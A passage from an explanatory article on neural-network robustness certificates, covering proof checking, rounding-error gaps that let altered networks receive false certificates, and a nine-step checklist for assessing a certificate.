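- If $x_1 < x_2$, the second neuron outputs 0, so the margin is $x_1 + x_2 - 0.1$, which is at least $0.6 + 0.1 - 0.1 = 0.6$.

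The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover the box and that the arithmetic is right. It doesn't depend on how the verifier found the cases, so it can be much shorter than the verifier and easier to trust.

Proofs for larger networks are hard to check mainly because branch and bound could produce millions of cases, each with its own bounds to store and recheck. Exact arithmetic adds to the work. Murray found it prohibitively slow at scale even for computing the constants of weight matrices, so he replaced it with 64-bit arithmetic that tracks its rounding error.

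Proof-producing verifiers are also tied to particular tools. Zhou and colleagues point out that they can't check most independently developed verifiers. The 2026 competition did not require proofs, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a long-term goal.

A checked proof may still concern exact arithmetic rather than the arithmetic the deployed network uses. The certifier that Murray attacked was formally verified, but it still issued false certificates for the networks he had altered. His own method has a different weakness, because he proved the theory in Rocq, a proof-checking program, but ran a separate Python certifier that nobody has verified.

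### A checklist for someone handed a certificate

1. Match the files. The certificate should identify the exact weights and specification, for example by a checksum. If someone has since fine-tuned, compressed or quantised the network, the proof is about a different network. Also read the specification itself, since a badly written one can make a correct proof worthless.
2. Ask who supplied the network. If it came from someone with a reason to deceive, don't rely on a proof for exact arithmetic. Require one that accounts for rounding, or retrain the network from trusted code and data.
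3. Find out what "proved" means. It may refer to a sound proof, a statistical guarantee or a failed search for violations. Some tools offer more than one of these. NNV, for instance, has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees.
4. Compare the arithmetic. Record the number format, hardware, library version and batch size of the deployed program, and ask which of them the proof takes into account.
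5. Ask for the proven lower bound on the margin, not just the verdict. Run the deployed program and a 64-bit version on many inputs, including attacked ones, and compare their margins. If the proven bound is thousands of times larger than the biggest difference, rounding is unlikely to matter in an ordinary network. This is a measurement and not a guarantee, and it offers little protection against a network built to deceive.
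6. Attack the deployed program inside the certified boxes. A single success refutes the certificate, whatever the cause.
7. Check the verifier's version and its results on SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU. Then run a second verifier on a sample of the proofs, preferably one that doesn't share code with the first. SuperSimple, for example, uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so the two could share a bug.
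8. If the verifier can produce a checkable proof, run the checker yourself.
9. Repeat the relevant steps after every change to the weights, software or hardware. A new library version can change the order of addition even when the network file stays the same.
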